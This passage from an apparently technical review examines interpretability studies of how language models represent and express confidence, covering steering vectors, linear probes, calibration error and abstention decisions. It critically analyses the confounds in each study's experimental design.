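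Steering also raised the correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy, for example from 0.38 to 0.69 in Llama 3.1 8B on NQ-Open. This increase was partly a result of the method, because the researchers used semantic entropy to set how strongly they steered each answer towards uncertainty. Errors in measuring entropy therefore also affect the steering. In one example, a model repeatedly named the correct winner of the 2013 Grand National but varied details such as the jockey, giving an entropy of 1.83. After steering, the model declined to answer.

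These results show that a vector can change how uncertain a model sounds while only slightly reducing the number of correct answers. They don't show how the network represents its internal confidence, because the researchers compared the values of the two measures rather than the directions that encode them.

### One question with eleven instructions

Miao and Ungar varied the stated confidence for the same question, which reduced the problem of comparing different questions. They studied the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on MATH (mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), TriviaQA and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). In a "pure confidence" prompt, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could solve a problem, without solving it.

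The researchers used 11 versions of each question, ten with a note that pushed the rating up or down and one without a note. The note meant to produce the lowest ratings described the model as "extremely uncertain" about its mathematical abilities. For each question, they averaged the activations for ratings above 75 and subtracted the average for ratings below 25. The steering vector is the average of these differences over all questions that had both high and low ratings.

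Suppose the activation for question q with note k is

h = a_q + b_k + e_qk,

where a_q is the effect of the question, b_k is the effect of the note and e_qk is their interaction. Subtracting within a question removes a_q, so the difficulty and familiarity of the question can't contribute directly to the vector. This is a clear improvement over comparing different questions.

Within a question, every difference in activation must come from the notes, although Miao and Ungar state that their design also controls for the framing of the prompt. They recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model produced a rating, so the same question with the same note always gives the same activation, even if the model's rating is 80 in one sample and 20 in another.

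The notes differ in more than the requested level of confidence. Six of the ten open with a warning about making important decisions and being confident in a wrong answer. The version of the prompt meant to produce the highest ratings has no note, so it is also the shortest. The vector could therefore encode caution, the presence of a warning or the length of the prompt as well as stated confidence. One could test this by fitting the vector on some notes and trying it on others that produce similar ratings with different wording.

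### Comparing the two probes

To find a direction for accuracy, Miao and Ungar used a "pure correctness" prompt that asked for an answer and didn't mention confidence. They sampled 50 answers to each question and took the share that were correct as the model's accuracy on it. They then predicted this share from the activations at the end of the prompt, using ridge regression, which finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

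Σ(y − w · h − b)² + λ‖w‖².

Here y is the accuracy, and the last term penalises large weights. In Qwen2.5 7B, the scores for correct and incorrect answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart, which would give an AUROC of about 0.91 if both groups were normally distributed with equal spread. The best test R², the share of variation the probe explains, was 0.55. A second ridge probe, trained on the confidence prompt, predicted the stated rating with an R² of up to 0.85.

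Miao and Ungar call the weight vectors for stated confidence and accuracy orthogonal because their cosine was below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model has the information needed to state its confidence accurately but doesn't use it.

The two probes come from different prompts. The confidence prompt ends with "Confidence:", where the model is about to write a number. The correctness prompt ends with instructions on how to format the answer. Activations at these two points probably differ a lot, so even probes for the same property could have different weights. Fitted weights can also be almost perpendicular when the underlying features overlap, as explained earlier. Running the accuracy probe on activations from the confidence prompt would test whether it finds the same information there.

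*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) avoids the problem of separate prompts by training probes for correctness and for stated confidence on the same activations, taken from 3,000 TriviaQA trials at many layers and token positions. The probes' scores still aren't directly comparable, because the correctness score is an AUROC and the stated confidence score is an R².

### When the cosine is no longer zero

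Miao and Ungar also computed both directions as differences in means, using a single prompt for each comparison. With the confidence prompt, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions reached 0.26 at layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B. With a "joint" prompt, which asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem, the cosine reached −0.63 at layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this reversal the "reasoning contamination effect".

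Neither value fits a simple claim that the two directions are orthogonal. But these values also can't establish that the directions overlap or oppose each other, because the researchers didn't balance confidence against accuracy. Suppose the true directions, C for stated confidence and A for accuracy, are perpendicular and have length 1. If the high–low labels have a correlation of ρ and each group is half the data, the two differences in means are 2(C + ρA) and 2(A + ρC), and their cosine is

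2ρ / (1 + ρ²).

A correlation of 0.13 between the labels would give a cosine of 0.26, and a correlation of −0.35 would give about −0.63. The reversal in sign could therefore arise just because the model, under the joint prompt, gave higher ratings to problems it got wrong. Weighting the four combinations of confidence and accuracy equally would distinguish this explanation from a change in the network's geometry.

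"Reasoning contamination" is also a doubtful name, because the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, and the joint prompt requires the rating first. The confidence prompt ends where the rating should go, while the joint prompt ends with the format for the final answer. The reversal could come from this difference, from the model preparing to solve the problem, or from both.

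### Removing whole subspaces

Comparing one direction for each property can miss information that the two properties share in other directions, so Miao and Ungar also compared larger subspaces. They reduced matched activations to 200 dimensions and applied a version of iterative nullspace projection with ridge probes. This gave ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence.

The average angle between the confidence and accuracy subspaces was 76.0 to 79.6 degrees, compared with 79.1 for random subspaces. Removing the ten accuracy directions left 96–99% of the R² for stated confidence. Removing the ten confidence directions had a larger effect on accuracy, leaving 72–96% of its R². Removing a property's own ten directions reduced its R² to about zero.

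These tests are stronger evidence than the cosine between two probes because they use matched activations and allow each property to have several directions. They show that most of the information for predicting the rating lies outside the directions that predict accuracy.

Miao and Ungar interpret a further test as evidence of separate representations, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. They predicted each property using only the other's directions, which gave an R² of at most 0.056. This R² depends on how closely the ratings follow accuracy. If the correlation between them is 0.2, even a perfect measure of accuracy explains only 4% of the variation in ratings. The low R² could therefore be another sign that the ratings are poorly calibrated, which the researchers already knew.

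### Steering the rating

The vector from the 11 prompts changed stated confidence in all three models. In Llama, the average rating on MATH was 45.3 without steering, 18.2 at α = −0.75 and 85.8 at α = 0.75. At α = ±0.75, the added vector is three-quarters as long as an average activation. A vector from MATH also changed ratings on the other three datasets, and vectors from base models changed the ratings of instruction-tuned ones. For instance, the rating from Llama's instruction-tuned version fell from 87.8 to 11.4 at α = −0.75.

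Llama's average unsteered rating on MMLU was 48.5 in the main experiment and 18.7 in the test of the MATH vector. The choice of vector can't explain this difference, because no vector is applied at α = 0. The prompts or samples were probably different, so the sizes of the effects aren't directly comparable. The results also lack a control with random vectors, which had a sizeable effect when Ji and colleagues tested them.

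Steering the confidence ratings couldn't affect accuracy, because the model solved the problems in a separate, unsteered run. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether stated confidence and accuracy are causally independent. When the researchers steered a model that solved problems and rated its confidence in the same response, larger changes in confidence came with larger losses in accuracy. This could mean that the two are linked, or that strong enough steering in any direction disrupts mathematical reasoning.

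Separate runs are useful for improving calibration. Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to predict how often the model would solve each problem, then chose the steering strength that should make the model state that number as its confidence. On MATH, expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping questions by confidence) fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but these figures give factors of 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4.

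The probe supplies the accurate number, and steering makes the model write it. This would work whether the two directions were perpendicular or overlapping, as long as the researchers could predict accuracy and control the rating.

### Hedges and numerical ratings

Ji and colleagues studied confidence expressed in words, and Miao and Ungar studied it as numbers. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) found in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* that these two forms responded very differently to the same intervention.

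Mazzaccara and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B short stories about an object hidden in one of three boxes. A story justifies certainty about where the object is if it rules out two boxes, but not if it rules out only one. The two versions differ by one premise, and the answer doesn't depend on facts from training. Unlike the trivia experiments, this contrast keeps familiarity with the facts constant.

The model was wrongly certain in 14% of the uncertain stories when it chose between words such as "is" and "might", and in 27% when it could reply "I don't know". When it rated its confidence from 1 to 5, it wrongly chose 5 in 80% of these stories.

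To find features related to uncertainty, the researchers used *transcoders*, networks similar to sparse autoencoders that approximate the computation done by part of a layer. They selected 20 features that were more active in uncertain stories and pushed the model towards words such as "might". Suppressing these features in stories where the model had hedged correctly reduced its accuracy from 99% to 0%, while suppressing random features had no effect.

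Amplifying the features had the opposite effect. It corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 cases in which the model should have replied "I don't know", but only one of 241 numerical ratings. Before the intervention, the model gave the rating 5 an average probability of 0.95 in these rating cases, so a modest amplification may have been too weak to change the number. In this small model, hedging and declining clearly depend on some of the same features. It is less clear whether ratings also depend on them, and a direction for hedging may not be a direction for stated confidence in general.

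Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found that a direction derived from confidence ratings also affected other behaviour. They studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Each time a model proposed an answer, the researchers appended the same request for a confidence rating from 0 to 9. They computed the direction by subtracting the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings. The fixed wording avoids the confound in the 11 prompts, but the high and low ratings come from different proposals, so the direction may partly encode how difficult a problem is.

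Directions from five datasets had cosines of at least 0.85 within each model. Steering with them changed both the ratings and how likely the model was to follow a proposed answer with a word such as "Wait" and recheck its work. Increasing confidence after a proposed answer shortened the rest of the response by about 1,300 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. This fits the idea that confidence can change without changing the model's knowledge. But 84–89% of the responses contained only one distinct answer, proposed repeatedly, so stopping earlier usually couldn't have changed the result. The ratings may also reflect commitment to an answer rather than its likely correctness, a possibility that *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) examines.

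### Evidence strength in clinical claims

A well-supported claim can still be false. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, compared the strength of evidence behind medical claims with the strength models stated, and then with truth. The study concerns evidence strength rather than expressed certainty, but it has a similar aim and shows how cosines can mislead.

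The dataset contains 45,134 claims, of which 20,611 have one of four grades: high, moderate, low or very low. Tayebi Arasteh ran them through 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, trained linear classifiers on the activations and separately asked the models to grade each claim. The classifiers' predictions were correct for 47.0% of claims in the median model. The models' stated grades were correct for 22.2%, below the 25% expected by chance.

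The accuracy gap exaggerates the difference between the classifiers and the stated grades. The low grade made up 48.5% of the test claims, so a classifier that always chose it would have been slightly more accurate than the median classifier. The classifiers could learn how common each grade was from their training data, but models without examples lacked this information. Rank correlation with the true grade is a fairer comparison. Its median was 0.34 for the classifiers and −0.03 for the stated grades, so the activations contained some information missing from the answers.

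Much of that information probably came from vocabulary. A classifier based only on words and short sequences of characters had an AUROC of 0.789, compared with a median of 0.718 for the activations, and combining the two didn't help. When Tayebi Arasteh trained on two grading systems and tested on a third, AUROC fell to 0.52. The classifiers therefore seem to detect the language of particular sources more than a general property of evidence.

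Grade and truth were strongly associated in the original collection. To separate them, Tayebi Arasteh built a balanced grid with 2,000 true and 2,000 false claims at the low grade, and 117 of each at the high grade. The table compares the grade direction with a truth direction fitted to claims from one source.

| Dataset | Cosine between grade and truth directions | AUROC for predicting truth from the grade direction |
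|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 0.012 | 0.842 |
| Balanced grid | 0.000 | 0.504 |

The cosine was almost zero in both datasets, but the grade direction predicted truth well in one and not at all in the other. Balancing the cells removed the correlation between the labels, a confound that showed up in the prediction test but not in the cosine.

The grid still doesn't isolate evidence strength. The high-grade claims came from different sources than most of the low-grade ones, and classifiers separated the two grades with an AUROC of 0.999, so the grade direction could be a direction for the source. Truth was also hard to detect, with a median AUROC of only 0.585 among low-grade claims, and a poorly estimated truth direction would have a small cosine with almost any other direction. The results are good evidence that the direction separating these two groups of claims doesn't predict truth,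 but weaker evidence that models represent evidence strength separately from truth.

Tayebi Arasteh also steered six models along the grade direction and measured how certain their answers were. This had a larger effect than steering along random directions in only three models, and the overall difference wasn't significant. Tayebi Arasteh draws no causal conclusion from this. There is no obvious reason why a direction that mostly encodes vocabulary or source would change how confident a model sounds, so the result is little evidence about whether a better-isolated direction for evidence strength would change it.

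## Studies that sort a model's own answers into cells

The writer of a crossed dataset decides which cells each claim goes into. "Paris is in France" can follow both "It is certain that" and "It may be that", so the confident and hedged cells contain the same claims. In studies of a model's own answers, researchers ask the model questions, record the confidence it expresses and check whether it was right. They then sort the answers by confidence and correctness, so confidence is an observed factor rather than an assigned one.

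The cells therefore contain different questions. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and always rates its confidence at 90, then gets 30 of 100 hard questions right and always rates its confidence at 50. Its high-confidence answers are right three times as often as its low-confidence answers, but within each set, right and wrong answers get the same rating. A direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence answers could represent how easy the question is.

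Sorting can also create an association between unrelated properties. Suppose there are 25 answers for each combination of strong or weak evidence and fluent or awkward wording. A model commits to every answer except those with both weak evidence and awkward wording. Among the answers it commits to, all 25 awkward ones have strong evidence, but only 25 of the 50 fluent ones do. Fluency now looks like a sign of weak evidence because the awkward answers with weak evidence are missing.

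Looking only at the answers a model commits to can also shrink the association between stated confidence and correctness. Suppose stated confidence is normally distributed and averages 0.3 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If the model commits only when its confidence is above the midpoint between the two averages, the right and wrong answers it commits to differ in average confidence by only 0.11 standard deviations.

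### Answering, rating and committing

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran asked whether a model's stated confidence follows the correctness of its answer or its readiness to stand by that answer. The experiment had three steps, each with its own prompt:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It sees its answer again and rates how likely it is to be correct, using one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Nothing in the prompt mentions the next step.
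3. It sees the answer once more and either commits, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains, which replaces it with "I don't know".

Kumaran also collected numerical ratings from 0 to 100. The measure of internal confidence was the probability the model gave its chosen option, calculated as

p = exp(ℓ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T).

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the chosen option, the sum runs over all options, and T is a constant fitted on separate questions to bring the probabilities close to the model's accuracy.

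The main tests used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B without step-by-step reasoning. The questions were short factual ones from SimpleQA, with three wrong options added to each, and science and mathematics ones from MMLU-Pro, with ten options each. In all eight combinations of model and question set, the model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

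The cells were far from equal. These counts follow from the published rates:

| | Right, committed | Right, abstained | Wrong, committed | Wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 445 | 829 | 112 | 614 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 241 | 6 | 227 | 26 |

Gemma 4 gave a valid label for 391 of its 500 MMLU-Pro answers, so its smallest cell may have contributed fewer than six ratings.

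The label ratings predicted abstention better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher (median difference 0.13). For option probability, the median difference was only 0.02. The original prompt urged caution and warned that some questions had no correct option. A neutral prompt cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the difference between the two confidence measures remained.

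### Correctness and decision in a two-by-two table

To compare the two factors directly, Kumaran sorted the answers by correctness and decision and calculated *partial eta squared* for each:

η² = SS_effect / (SS_effect + SS_residual).

SS stands for sum of squares, a measure of variation. SS_effect is the variation in the ratings that one factor accounts for, and SS_residual is the variation left over within the cells. If the decision accounts for 30 units and 70 are left over, its partial eta squared is 30 / (30 + 70) = 0.3. This calculation leaves out variation due to correctness.

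The decision had effects of 0.11 to 0.48 on the label ratings, and correctness had effects of 0.00 to 0.05. The ranges were similar for the numerical ratings (0.04 to 0.43 for the decision and 0.00 to 0.06 for correctness) after Kumaran excluded one combination in which almost every rating was 100. The effects on option probability were less consistent. On SimpleQA, correctness had the larger effect in Qwen (0.14, compared with 0.02 for the decision), but the decision had the larger effect in GPT-4o (0.27, compared with 0.13 for correctness).

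A large decision effect doesn't show that the ratings contain anything besides an estimate of correctness. In the earlier example of a shrinking association, confidence is only information about correctness plus random noise, and the model commits when confidence is high enough. For that example, the same analysis would give an effect of about 0.63 for the decision and 0.01 for correctness. Kumaran acknowledges that this kind of threshold could produce both the two-by-two results and the difference in AUROC.

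### Separating two accounts of the rating

Kumaran therefore compares two accounts of a rating v:

- v = z + noise, where z is the model's evidence that its answer is correct.
- v = z + d, where d is a readiness to commit that has nothing to do with correctness.

In both accounts, the model commits when v exceeds a threshold. To distinguish the accounts, Kumaran used option probability as a stand-in for z, predicted each rating from it with a linear regression, and subtracted the prediction from the actual rating to get the *residual*. Kumaran expected the residual to predict nothing if it was only noise, and to predict the decision but not correctness if it contained d.

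The residuals of the label ratings predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but their median for correctness was 0.49, about chance. Kumaran also did the reverse, removing from option probability whatever the label ratings could predict. That residual still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

Kumaran concludes that the ratings partly reflect a readiness to commit. But the residual would also be related to the decision under the noise account as stated. If the model commits whenever v is high enough, noise that raises v makes it more likely to commit. In the typical combination, option probability explained 11% of the variation in the label ratings. If the other 89% were pure noise and the threshold were at the average rating, the residual would predict abstention with an AUROC of about 0.96. The residual would be unrelated to abstention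 only if the noise affected the rating but not the decision.

In several combinations, the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, which Kumaran takes as evidence against the noise account. The subtraction could instead have produced these reversals. Gemma 4 gave a numerical rating of 100 to 98.6% of the MMLU-Pro answers it rated, and the few lower ratings give the regression a slight upward slope. Among the answers rated 100, the residual is therefore a constant minus a small multiple of option probability, so it ranks them in the opposite order from option probability. Option probability had an AUROC of 0.80 for correctness here, and the residual had 0.215, close to the 0.20 that an exact reversal would give. The label ratings vary more, but with only ten levels they could show a milder version of the same effect.

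The results still show that the rating and the later decision share a factor that option probability doesn't capture and that predicts correctness poorly. This factor could be a readiness to commit, or it could be a mistake that affects both, as when a wrong answer seems convincing, so the model rates it highly and commits to it.

Four models that reason step by step showed a similar pattern on four question sets. The ratings predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, by a median of 0.16. The sizes of the two-by-two effects are less certain, because the main text gives medians of 0.25 for the decision and 0.06 for correctness, while the supplement gives 0.14 and 0.05. Option probability is also a poor measure of evidence in these models, because their reasoning has usually determined the answer before they choose an option.

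### Where the rating comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* traces how Gemma 3 27B produces confidence ratings for its own answers to TriviaQA questions. In the prompt, the answer is followed by a line break, instructions for the rating, and a final colon, after which the model writes the rating. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the instructions. If changing those activations changes the rating, the network must have already computed something relevant to confidence by that point.

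Steering at the line break changed the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break, or at the colon before the answer, where the model predicts the answer's first token. This is consistent with the network evaluating an answer once it is complete and retrieving that evaluation later.

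The researchers copied the line break's activation from one question to another to check that it carries information about confidence and not just about the answer's content. Copying from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one lowered the model's confidence rating, and copying in the other direction raised it. Copying between answers with similar confidence caused no comparable shift.

They also blocked attention between selected tokens. With a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, preventing the final colon from attending to the line break changed the rating in up to 21% of trials. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed the rating in about 10%, no more than a control. With the original, longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect. The researchers suggest that in the longer prompt the information can travel through the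 many tokens in between.

Several measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Another analysis of the same position gives about 75%, so the exact share is uncertain, but the ratings clearly reflect more than token probabilities. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini check the answers for hedging, and none contained words such as "maybe", so the ratings don't reflect hedging either. The direction used for steering therefore can't represent hedging words, although the high- and low-confidence answers came from different questions.

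Probes could also read both correctness and the rating from the token after the line break, even though steering there had no effect.

### Steering the decision to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested how internal confidence affects the decision to answer. They gave models 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o got 63.7% right in the first round. In the second, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its accuracy rose because it abstained more often on questions it would have got wrong.

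Option probability from the first round predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. When this probability was about 77%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer.

The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B. To build the steering vector, they sorted the model's correct answers by the difference between the probability of the best real option and the probability of abstaining. The vector was the average activation for 25 answers with a large difference minus the average for 25 with a small one. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, as expected when it answers questions it would otherwise have skipped.

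This is a large effect, but the vector was already partly a direction for abstaining, because the researchers chose the trials by the probability of abstaining. Their analysis of how the steering works has a related problem. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26.2% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. They measure the shift in confidence as the change in the probability of the best real option minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every real option. Their measure of confidence is therefore almost the same quantity as the decision it is meant to explain.

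In the last part of the study, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, and varied T from 0 to 100. The threshold is an assigned factor because every question appears with every value of T. The results depended on the prompt's wording. With the original prompt, Gemma 3 abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%, so Gemma's results describe its behaviour with a prompt that was unusually effective at making it abstain.

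### Probes for the decision and for correctness

In the commit-or-abstain experiment, Kumaran avoided circular trial selection by recording activations just after the answer, before any prompt about abstaining. One linear probe predicted whether the answer was correct, and another predicted whether the model would later abstain. On 2,000 SimpleQA answers from Gemma 4 31B, the decision probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 at layer 38, while the correctness probe levelled off at about 0.66. At the last token of the question, before the answer, the decision probe reached at most 0.68 and the correctness probe at most 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appears only after the model has answered.

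The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was −0.01. In Gemma 3 27B, it was −0.025 according to the text and −0.01 according to a figure caption. Kumaran calls the directions approximately orthogonal.

Correlated labels can't have affected the Gemma 4 result much, because the model abstained after 14.1% of right answers and 16.9% of wrong ones, a correlation of only 0.04 between correctness and decision. But this also makes the small cosine less surprising, since it partly reflects how the model behaved. If a model's decision has almost nothing to do with correctness, a direction that predicts the decision well can't also predict correctness well.

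The correctness probe was also weak, so noise may have made the cosine smaller, which a split-half check would reveal.

Kumaran also projected the activations onto the decision probe and found two clusters, with 15.7% of the answers in the smaller one. The model abstained on 15.3%, and Kumaran interprets the clusters as a nearly all-or-nothing commitment that exists before the model is asked to decide. How well the clusters support this interpretation depends on whether the probe was trained on the same answers. With 2,000 answers and several thousand dimensions, a linear probe can separate even arbitrary labels in its own training data. Kumaran states that the AUROC values come from held-out answers, but doesn't say whether the clusters do. The AUROC of 0.94 is therefore better evidence than the clusters that the activations predict the decision.

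#### Removing the overlap before steering

To test whether stated confidence has its own effect on abstention, Kumaran computed two vectors in Gemma 4. One is the difference in means between the 100 answers with the highest confidence ratings and the 100 with the lowest. The other is the same difference for option probability. Kumaran then projected the probability vector out of the rating vector, leaving v_rest.

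Kumaran added v_rest, scaled to 12% of the activation's length, at the end of the prompt that asks the model to commit or abstain. Steering towards low confidence increased abstention, and steering towards high confidence reduced it by a smaller amount, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. Abstention also shifted when Kumaran steered with the probability vector after removing the part along the rating vector.

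Ratings and option probability are correlated, so the projection probably removed too much, as in the 80:20 example, and left v_rest pointing slightly away from option probability. Steering towards low confidence would then make the model a little more confident in its option and less likely to abstain, but the opposite happened. This result makes it more likely that stated confidence has an effect of its own.

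The experiment compared steered runs with unsteered runs, not with runs steered by random vectors of the same length. Random disturbance is unlikely to explain why steering raised abstention in one direction and lowered it in the other, but it could account for some of the size of the effect. The experiment also can't test whether steering changes the truth of the answer, because the answer was already fixed when the steering took place.

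### Correctness and the model's own verdict

Lu used a simpler expression of confidence, asking models whether they believed their own answers and comparing the yes or no replies with whether those answers were correct. The study tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a film character.

Lu had each model answer every question eight times, kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and put one answer of each kind per question into the dataset. Every question therefore contributes equally to the right and wrong cells, which partly solves the problem of cells containing different questions. The model's own verdict still determines whether an answer counts as endorsed or rejected, so Lu describes the verdict as measured, not experimentally assigned.

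Lu excluded weak verdicts by keeping a pair only if the probability of "yes" was at most 0.3 or at least 0.7 for both answers. This left 362 of 1,584 pairs of mathematics answers for OLMo-3-7B and 2,307 of 2,703 for Qwen2.5-7B. The cells for Qwen2.5-7B were very uneven. The model endorsed 2,139 right answers and rejected 168, and it endorsed 1,719 wrong answers and rejected 588.

Excluding weak verdicts strengthens the contrast between yes and no, but not the contrast between correct and incorrect answers. If the state behind the verdict has a normal distribution, splitting it at the mean gives two groups whose averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart. Dropping the middle third first raises the gap to 2.2. Lu found the same pattern with other cutoffs, so the choice of 0.7 doesn't seem to explain the results.

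#### Which direction transfers

The table gives the results of Lu's tests across subjects, which used only right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Each value is an AUROC averaged over the middle and later layers. A value above 0.5 means the direction ranks these answers by the property it is supposed to represent.

| Model | Self-judgement, maths to films | Self-judgement, films to maths | Correctness, maths to films | Correctness, films to maths |
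|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

A plain difference in means between right and wrong answers, which does not use the model's verdicts, also ranked the wrong but endorsed answers higher in every test, as the correctness direction did. The contrast between self-judgement and correctness remained after Lu adjusted for answer length, answer probability and differences between questions.

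Lu also applied the directions to MMLU and TruthfulQA, inserting each option as if the model had chosen it. This makes correctness an assigned factor, because every question appears with both right and wrong answers. The self-judgement direction ranked the conflicting answers as expected in all 16 tests, with AUROC between 0.54 and 0.82. The correctness direction had an AUROC below 0.5 in all of them. Some cells became very small in a further check that used a different format for the verdict. One model had only four MMLU answers that were right but rejected.

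#### Why a balanced correctness direction could follow the verdict

The correctness direction gives all four cells equal weight, which should keep the model's yes-or-no verdict from affecting it. But yes or no is a coarse measure of self-judgement. Among the answers a model endorses, the right ones may have a "yes" probability of 0.98 and the wrong ones 0.85. The correctness direction then still includes this difference in self-judgement.

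In the earlier example, sorting by decision reduced the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers from 0.3 to 0.11 standard deviations. If the activations represented only self-judgement, with no separate direction for correctness, the "correctness" direction would come entirely from that remaining 0.11. It would therefore point the same way as self-judgement and rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones.

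The reversals may therefore mean that these activations contain little information about correctness apart from the model's own evaluation, or they may come from an overlap between two real directions, as in Lu's equation. Matching right and wrong answers on the exact probability of "yes" and then refitting the correctness direction could distinguish these explanations. If the leftover difference caused the reversals, they should shrink.

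Neither explanation supports a transferable correctness direction in these models. The study gives good evidence that a probe trained on correctness can follow a model's verdict instead, at least on questions the model gets right only some of the time.

### How separate the directions are

Kumaran compared two pairs of directions, with very different results:

| Directions | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
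|---|---|---|
| Later decision and correctness | −0.01 | −0.025 |
| Stated confidence and option probability | 0.35 to 0.48 | about 0.80 |

The first row is consistent with Miao and Ungar's claim that models represent correctness separately from stated confidence. The second row doesn't show that they also represent internal confidence separately from stated confidence. In Gemma 3, the direction for stated confidence was so close to the direction for option probability that Kumaran didn't try to steer the model with the part left after removing their overlap.

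Some of this similarity comes from correlated labels. On SimpleQA, the label ratings and option probability had rank correlations of 0.18 in Gemma 4 and 0.32 in Gemma 3. The formula applied earlier to Miao and Ungar's directions gives cosines of about 0.35 and 0.58 for these correlations, even if the underlying directions are perpendicular. Correlated labels could explain much of the overlap in Gemma 4, but probably not all of it in Gemma 3. Some of the same answers may also be in both top groups, which would add shared sampling error. A test with equal numbers of answers in all four combinations of high or low rating and high or low option probability would remove both problems.

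The two kinds of comparison also use different methods. The decision and correctness directions are probe weights, which training can shift away from the directions of other features, while the confidence directions are differences in means. Computing all four directions with both methods would show how much of the difference between the rows comes from the method.

Two studies from autumn 2026 are consistent with the link between confidence and commitment, but they do not show how separate the directions are. Tran's frozen probe favoured wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B repeated, much as Lu's correctness direction favoured wrong answers that the model endorsed, but Tran's result did not hold in most of the other models. Cheng and colleagues' steering affected rechecking, which suggests that a direction for stated confidence affects whether a model stands by what it has written, as it did in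 Kumaran's experiment.

None of these studies includes familiarity as a factor. An unfamiliar question is likely to produce a wrong answer, a low rating and a decision to abstain, so familiarity could contribute to all the directions they compare. Kumaran adjusted the SimpleQA ratings for difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered each question correctly in 20 runs, and this made little difference to the results for the label ratings. But a question that is easy for GPT-4o may be unfamiliar to Gemma 3. Researchers could instead sort the questions by whether each model can recall the answer without seeing any options. The multiple-choice version would still yield some right answers to unfamiliar questions, because a model guessing among four options is right about a quarter of the time.
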